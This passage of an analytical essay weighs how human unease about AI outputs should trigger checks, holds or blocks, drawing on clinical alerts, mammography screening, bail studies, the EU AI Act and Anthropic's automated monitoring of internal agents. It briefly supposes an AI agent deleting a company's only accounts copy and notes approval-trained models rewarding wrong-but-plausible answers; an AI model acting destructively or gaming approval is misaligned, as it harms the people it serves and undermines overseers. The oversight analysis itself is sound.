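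Following every alert also has drawbacks. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. A PPV of about 50% would be excellent by the standards of general practice, but Mitchell objects that bedside staff must evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

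### Who may override

Hospitals seem to differ in whether they let nurses override an algorithm. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to. The union has an interest in such results, and as Beebe's case shows, nurses and hospitals can describe the same rule differently.

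Requiring permission to override an AI system is a form of escalation, and it is reasonable when there is time. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, described the practical difficulty for nurses whose supervisor is "three floors away". Liz Ortega, a California legislator, told Capitol Weekly that health workers are blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Both introduced bills to protect overrides.

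| Bill | Main provision | Status in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 2575, California | No retaliation against workers for following or overriding an output | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| AB 1979, California | Clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
| Right to Override Act, US Senate | Employers must allow timely overrides and may not punish them | In committee since October 2025 |
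| HB 4804, Illinois | Nurses keep control of AI that supports clinical decisions | Introduced |

Ortega's bill would have required clinics and hospitals to tell staff in writing that they may override an output, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an output was the real cause of the harm, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards, and that the bill's standard of proof was impractical. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac points out that Newsom's message did not discuss the liability provision. California clinicians will therefore have a right to their own judgement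 from January, but no new protection from an employer who dislikes how they use it.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* goes further. It would let professionals override an output whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient. The bill does not require a reason, so an unexplained feeling would be enough. Because it defines an override as any decision contrary to the output, it would protect a nurse who skips a blood test as fully as one who withholds dangerous fluids. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists three sponsors, all Democrats, and the bill had not left committee by late August 2026.

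The Act would also forbid employers to share data on an identifiable clinician's overrides, except in a few cases such as a malpractice suit. That protects nurses, but it makes it harder to tell them how often their doubts were right. A hospital could still review how well the software performs. A committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers would meet every quarter to suggest improvements. If many nurses overrode the same alert, the committee could ask whether the alert was at fault, which is probably the most useful thing to learn from overrides.

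### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On its 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo made a move that hardly any professional would have made. The English-language commentators, one of them a professional of the highest rank, found it very strange and at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game and later the match, four games to one, and many players came to admire the move.

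The commentators were right that AlphaGo's move was unusual. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later said that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Their only mistake was assuming that a move so unusual for a human must be bad. A GP who notices something unusual about a patient can usually assume that it is a bad sign, because healthy bodies resemble one another and nobody expects a patient to become healthier in a way no doctor has seen. But an AI system can be unusual either because it is broken or because it is better than the people watching it.

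Three days later, AlphaGo lost the fourth game after a real mistake on move 79. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust all its strange moves would have been wrong this time.

In Go, the final score eventually shows who was right, and nobody was harmed while the commentators waited for it. If they had been able to take back moves that looked wrong to them, they might have undone one of AlphaGo's best moves.

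### Software that asks for a second look

Radiologists in Germany have tried the reverse, where software alerts the radiologist, who then responds. In the country's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either finds the images suspicious, both discuss them with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for more tests.

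The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could read the X-rays in their usual software or in a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these X-rays without knowing that the software had flagged them. If the radiologist found nothing, the viewer displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

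In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer. Among those 260,739 women, radiologists and software disagreed in both directions:

| | Software suspicious, radiologist not | Software "normal", a radiologist suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | does not apply |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
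| Cancers per 100 examinations | 9.1 | 0.25 |

An alert from the software triggered a mandatory second look by the radiologist, who rejected more than half of the alerts. An accepted alert could lead to a diagnosis only after a consensus conference and then further tests. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds for examinations the software had not classified.

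After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls did not rise. Without adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The adjustment matters a lot because the radiologists chose, examination by examination, when to use the viewer, and they used it more often for X-rays that were easy for the software. Eisemann and colleagues checked their result in several ways and it held up, but the study was not a randomized trial, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

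More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused the woman any problems. The rate of invasive cancers rose by 0.4 per 1,000, but the confidence interval includes zero. The second radiologist might also have found some of the 204 cancers in the table without help, so they can't all be counted as extra.

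### How often people's doubts are right

The last column of the PRAIM table is one of the few large counts of how often people were right to doubt an AI's all-clear, which was about 1 time in 400. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had not read the examinations the AI marked "normal", cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, and recalls 15% below.

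The software's alarms are not necessarily about 36 times better than the radiologists' suspicions. The safety net covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, whereas radiologists sent 12.4% to a consensus conference, and rarer alarms usually have a higher PPV. The "normal" tag also went to the easiest examinations, where there was little cancer to find. Nobody can calculate the radiologists' sensitivity either, because women whom nobody suspected of having cancer had no further tests.

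Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, measures how well an observer can tell faulty cases from sound ones, separately from how easily the observer raises an alarm. If evidence follows a normal distribution in both groups with the same spread, that ability is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean. For GPs' gut feelings about cancer, with a pooled sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.85, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.04), or about 0.8. An observer who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

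Suppose someone with this ability reviews 10,000 outputs from an AI system, 10 of them faulty, and flags 4 of the faulty outputs and about 1,500 sound ones. If each flag leads to a two-minute check, the checks take about 50 hours. If the same reviewer were told to flag less readily and flagged only 200 sound outputs, they would catch 1 of the 10 faulty ones. Instructions to be more careful or less fussy change how many faulty and sound outputs the reviewer flags, but they do not raise d′. Raising d′ takes better information, better training or faults that are easier to see.

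Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly describe human oversight as monitoring a system for signs of trouble and then intervening. They accept professional judgement as a reason to intervene, alongside fixed criteria and legal rules, and list interventions ranging from flagging a case to halting a process. They say detection depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. They also warn that overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes introduce their own errors.

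They give no figures for how often an overseer's doubt is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research on oversight mixed. People caught automated systems' errors in some studies, but training them or showing them the system's confidence helped inconsistently. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so people often cannot tell when to overrule the machine. But most such experiments ask people for a decision. Hardly anyone seems to have asked AI overseers to record an unexplained feeling about every case and then checked which cases were faulty, as the Flemish and Spanish researchers did for patients.

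### What GPs have and overseers may lack

Without such studies, one can only ask whether overseers have the regular cues and prompt feedback that make intuition trustworthy. GPs learn what is normal from thousands of patients, and human bodies do not change from one year to the next as AI systems do. GPT-4o had five major updates in under a year, and its testers had to get used to each new version.

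Users who do not know how a system works may also have the wrong idea of what is normal for it. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes research by Madeleine Clare Elish on staff using a sepsis alert that gave no reasons. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched the records for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The nurse might have doubted a correct alert about a patient whose notes lacked the expected words, and the doctor might have trusted every alert. The developers changed their training and documentation after hearing from nurses.

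Feedback varies more. OpenAI learned within days that its testers had been right, because so many people were using the update. If it had held the update back, it might never have found out. A radiologist who rejects a safety-net alert will hear of a mistake only if the woman is later diagnosed with cancer, and perhaps not even then. Feedback is likely to be worst where an AI system advises a stranger who acts on the advice and never reports back.

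Training a model on human approval can make matters worse, because it rewards answers that look right to people, including some that are wrong.

Overseers may also lose the skill their doubts depend on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and a change in workload could also have played a part. If the AI did cause the drop, it did so within three months.

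Younger staff may never acquire the skill. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians also warned that penalizing nurses for overriding an algorithm will make them rely on it more.

People can notice less without losing any skill. In PRAIM's control group, where no radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers, but they found 20. The shortfall may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which examinations to read with the viewer. It is also what one would expect if the "normal" tag made some of them look less closely.

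## Choosing between a check and a final decision

An overseer who feels uneasy about an AI system's output can let it through, block it or have someone check it. Letting it through ignores the alarm, and blocking it treats the alarm as a verdict. The argument for the check, which makes the alarm a trigger, rests on five claims:

1. An unexplained alarm carries some information about whether the output is faulty.
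2. Where faults are rare, most alarms are false.
3. A check costs less than blocking a sound output or missing a fault.
4. Somebody can carry out the check competently.
5. The absence of an alarm does not show that an output is sound.

Ignoring informative alarms wastes information, but if most alarms are false, blocking every output that raises one stops many sound outputs. A competent check that takes little effort avoids both problems. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that an output is sound, so the usual tests must also continue for outputs that raise none. Any of these claims can fail in practice, and some of the failures favour a final decision over a check.

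### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose overseers judge outputs as accurately as GPs judge cancer, with the pooled sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.85. Nobody has tested whether they do, so the figures are only illustrative. If the overseers review 10,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, they would feel alarm about 20 of the faulty outputs and about 1,490 of the 9,950 sound ones.

If overseers blocked every output that raised an alarm, they would block about 75 sound outputs for each fault they caught. If each alarm instead led to a check that detects 90% of faults and passes 95% of sound outputs, the checkers would examine about 1,510 outputs, stop 18 faults and wrongly block about 75 sound outputs in total. A check that detects only half of the faults would stop 10.

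| Response to an alarm | Faults stopped, out of 50 | Sound outputs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| Block the output | 20 | 1,490 |
| Check that detects 90% of faults | 18 | 75 |
| Check that detects 50% of faults | 10 | 75 |

The check misses two of the faults that the overseers had noticed, but it spares about 1,400 sound outputs. These figures assume that the check detects 90% of the faults that cause alarm, the same rate as for faults in general. It may do worse if it mainly misses faults that are hard to put into words, because an unexplained alarm is supposed to catch those faults.

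The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common faults are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were faulty, the overseers would be alarmed by 800 of them and by 1,200 sound ones, so blocking would stop only 1.5 sound outputs for each faulty one. Faults could become this common when a system meets cases unlike those in its training, or after a bad update like the one to GPT-4o. An organisation that has just confirmed several faults should therefore be more willing to block outputs because of unease.

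A lack of alarm is weak evidence that an output has no fault. In the example, it lowers the chance of a fault from 0.5% to about 0.35%. But the outputs that alarmed nobody still contain 30 of the 50 faults, so an organisation that stopped routinely testing them to save money would probably lose more than it gained from the alarms.

### How bad a missed fault has to be

The best response depends on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to block a sound output. Let a wrong block cost 1 unit and a missed fault F units, and suppose that each check costs a tenth of a unit in staff time and delay. The total costs for the 10,000 outputs are then:

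Ignoring: 50F

Blocking: 30F + 1,490

Checking: 32F + 75 + 150 = 32F + 225

The checking line uses the better of the two checks. Blocking is cheaper than ignoring when:

50F > 30F + 1,490

20F > 1,490

F > 74.5

Blocking outright is better than ignoring the alarm if a missed fault is more than about 75 times as bad as a wrong block. Checking is better than ignoring the alarm above 12.5 times, and better than blocking up to about 630 times.

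| Cost of a missed fault (F) | Ignore | Check, 90% | Check, 50% | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 500 | 545 | 625 | 1,790 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,825 | 2,225 | 2,990 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3,425 | 4,225 | 4,490 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 32,225 | 40,225 | 31,490 |

When an AI system drafts replies to customers, a wrong block takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time and a bad reply may require an apology and a refund, so F might be 10 or 20. When the system suggests drug doses, a wrong block takes up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time and an overdose can kill, so F could be many thousands. An uneasy pharmacist should therefore discard the suggestion and work out the dose by hand. Blocking does little harm there because a competent person can do the job instead.

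Some checks cause substantial losses themselves. If a check caused more than about 84% of the loss from a wrong block, the better check would never be the response with the lowest expected loss, whatever the value of F. For the check that detects half of the faults, the limit is about 44%.

By the same arithmetic, checking every output that raised no alarm would be worthwhile once a missed fault is about 47 times as harmful as a wrong block. Above that ratio, an organisation with enough checkers should check everything, and would use alarms at most to set the order. Alarms matter most when faults are only moderately harmful or when checkers are scarce, as they usually are.

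### Broken legs and bail hearings

The closest evidence on how informative overseers' unease might be comes from people who overrule statistical predictions, and most of it is discouraging.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good override. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but the professor has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The broken leg is easy to name and almost settles the question, and the formula leaves it out because broken legs are rare. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed on his patient in Nevada was the same kind of fact, so he had good grounds to refuse the fluids. An overseer who is alarmed but can't explain why may have noticed something just as decisive, or nothing at all, and can't tell which without a check.

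People seem to see more "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding a formula, than there are. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the review by Grove, Zald and colleagues that is the source of Kahneman and Klein's 136 comparisons, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. But the review compares clinicians with formulas, whereas an overseer's alarm is added to the software's output.

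Bail hearings come closer to that situation. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and they could override it. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The data come from a single US city, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges may also have had reasons they could state for many of their overrides, so the result doesn't directly measure hunches. It does show that experienced professionals can regularly overrule software without making better decisions.

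The judges' overrides were final decisions, since each one settled where the defendant would wait for trial. Equally uninformative alarms from overseers would do much less harm if they only triggered checks. Overseers who flagged 15% of outputs at random would flag seven or eight of the 50 faulty ones. Blocking every flagged output would stop about 200 sound outputs for each faulty one. Checking the flagged outputs would find few faults, as any 1,500 random checks would, but the organisation would at least learn how common faults are.

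An overseer who orders a check also usually learns whether the alarm was right, which is less common after a final decision. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back for trial, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. An overseer who blocks an output is in the same position. Checks let an organisation build a record of each overseer's accuracy. After 10,000 outputs, someone with the GPs' accuracy would have about 20 correct alarms and someone who flagged the same number at random would have seven or eight, so the organisation could usually tell them apart. It could then let the best overseers block outputs on their own, much as a court might want to give more freedom to the best tenth of its judges.

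How a system presents its recommendation also affects whether people go against it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Adding the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who is presumably blamed less for a mistake after following it.

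Public scrutiny does not solve this problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. Overseers who fear blame might similarly approve whatever the software recommends. If any alarm leads to a check, overseers can disagree more easily because they only have to ask for a second look. The checker should judge the output before seeing the software's recommendation, as the German radiologists did with the X-rays it had flagged.

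### Checks that find nothing

People can easily assume that a competent check exists when none does. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update, for example, was a poor check. The commentators who doubted AlphaGo's 37th move could not have settled the matter by asking another professional, who would probably have found it just as strange.

A second person who sees the same output and knows no more than the first is a weak check, because they may share the first person's unease for the same bad reason, or miss a fault for the same reason others did. A better check adds new information. For example, a checker can look up the sources an AI system cites, run the code it wrote, repeat the request in other words, or ask someone the result will affect.

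Reviewers can also approve cases without examining them. If they properly examined only one in ten of the alarming outputs and approved the rest, the check would stop about 2 faults instead of 18, and the organisation would still pay for the reviewers' time. On the costs above, such a check is never the cheapest response. It can also be worse than having no check, because everyone else assumes that somebody has examined the cases. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject cases without looking into them, as happened to some GPs when hospitals returned their referrals.

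An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping outputs with known faults into the queue. With 20 such outputs a month, it would soon see whether reviewers catch about 18 of them or about 10. This is probably the quickest way to learn whether a check works, though reviewers may not like it and it only covers faults that somebody already knows how to make.

### When blocking is right

Blocking an action because of an unexplained alarm is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, is about to delete the only copy of a company's accounts. If an uneasy employee blocks the deletion, the agent can still do it tomorrow, whereas nobody could recover the accounts once they were deleted. The block is a final decision on the action, but it does little more than delay it.

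Sometimes there is also too little time for a check. A nurse who sees an automatic pump deliver what looks like far too much of a drug should stop it before phoning anyone, if the patient can safely go without the drug for a few minutes. In other cases nobody is competent to check, or the people who should check approve everything. The choice is then between ignoring the alarm and blocking, so in the example a missed fault needs to be only 75 times as bad as a wrong block for blocking to be better.

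People who want a final decision will be tempted to say that there is no time for a check or that nobody else would understand. Organisations can limit this by listing in advance the actions that any alarm may stop, such as payments above a certain sum, deletions without a backup and messages to the public. Someone should still examine each blocked action afterwards. This comes too late to affect that case, but it shows whether the block was right and whether the action belongs on the list.

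This reasoning applies only when acting on unease would stop something, but dismissing an AI system's warning removes a protection. An overseer who can point to a "broken leg", a decisive fact the system missed, may dismiss the warning. One who has only a feeling should at least run a simple check first, like the blood test Melissa Beebe did.

### Holding an output until someone has looked

A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until a check is finished. Without one, the check may come too late, since an AI system can send an e-mail or publish a page long before anyone reads it. An uneasy overseer can impose a hold without judging whether the output is faulty. A hold on the GPT-4o update would have kept the previous version in place for some days while OpenAI looked for whatever had bothered its testers.

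However, holding an output for a check causes some loss. If the check and the delay together caused a loss of 0.6 units instead of 0.1, checking would minimize loss only when a missed fault is between about 55 and 255 times as harmful as a wrong block. Delays can also be dangerous. An AI system that steers a vehicle can't just stop responding, so a hold there has to mean a safe state, such as handing over to a driver who is ready or pulling over. Often only one step needs to be held. For example, an agent can keep drafting a contract while someone checks whether it should be allowed to sign.

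Held outputs can also pile up faster than people can check them. If the overseers in the example reviewed 10,000 outputs a day, they would hold about 1,510. At ten minutes a check, the work would take about 250 hours, or 32 people working eight hours each. A team of 20 could do only 960 checks a day, so the backlog would grow by about 550 a day. After five days, about 2,750 outputs would be waiting, nearly three days' work for the team. For the people who need those outputs, a hold that long is hardly different from a block.

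A hold therefore needs a time limit, and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens if the limit passes without a check. Releasing the output would mean ignoring the alarm, and blocking it would be a final decision, so the figure of 75 applies again. Outputs whose faults would cost less than that should be released when the time is up, and the others should stay blocked. An organisation that often reaches the limit has either too few checkers or overseers who are too easily alarmed.

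In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that police must be able to point to specific facts to justify stopping and searching someone, and that a hunch is not enough. The Court upheld the search in that case, in which a Cleveland detective had stopped three men and found guns on two of them. The detective couldn't say what had first drawn his attention, but his hunch led him to keep watching, and he saw two of the men repeatedly walk past the same shop window and look in. Watching was a check that took very little effort, and it gave him reasons for the stop. The Court's stricter standard makes sense for people, who have a right to walk down the street and may suffer from an officer's prejudice. Software has no such right, but a person waiting for its output, such as a loan applicant, may fairly ask for a reason if the hold goes on for long.

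### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system with a button or similar method. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

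Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to give a reason for rejecting an output, so an unexplained alarm is enough to reject one. It also doesn't require anyone to investigate the alarm. An employer could comply by giving a recruiter a button that rejects the software's ranking, and never look into why the recruiter keeps pressing it.

The article does require a check for systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. They must check every match, whether or not anyone feels uneasy. This makes sense because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, while a second look takes only minutes.

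None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Its reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for some products if existing product law protects people at least as well. A European nurse who distrusts a sepsis alert will therefore probably get no help from Article 14 before August 2028, and may not get any after that.

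### Thirty thousand agents

Even a good check is of little use if there are too many outputs for anyone to look at. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Monitoring software screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, after which about 50 a week reached a human.

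People could not have done this work themselves. If human overseers with the GPs' specificity had reviewed a billion decisions, they would have raised about 150 million false alarms. Checking those alarms at two minutes each would have taken five million hours, a month's work for about 31,000 people. Anthropic would have needed roughly one checker for each agent, in addition to the people who initially read the decisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at the company.

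Anthropic's arrangement uses both final decisions and checks. The first monitor makes final decisions, which is tolerable if a blocked agent can usually try something else or ask for help. The second triggers an automated check, and people see only the cases that remain. Outsiders can't judge how accurate either monitor is without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful. The Indian Express, in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, reports that OpenAI also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and disclosed six cases. Such reports would be more useful if they also counted false alarms.

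When software decides which transcripts people read, nobody gets the chance to feel uneasy about the faulty ones it passes. A company can have people read a random sample of the passed transcripts, but a small sample would mainly reveal common faults. If one in 1,000 of those transcripts were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain no faulty ones about 95% of the time.

Unease is probably more useful when it is about a whole system, as it was for OpenAI's testers, than when it is about a single output. Suppose a company prepares 20 new versions of a model in a year and two have a serious fault. Testers as accurate as the GPs would be alarmed by an average of 0.8 faulty versions and 2.7 sound ones, so between a fifth and a quarter of their alarms would be right. With only three or four alarms a year to check, the company could spend several days on each, and one correct alarm would protect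 everyone who would have used the faulty version.
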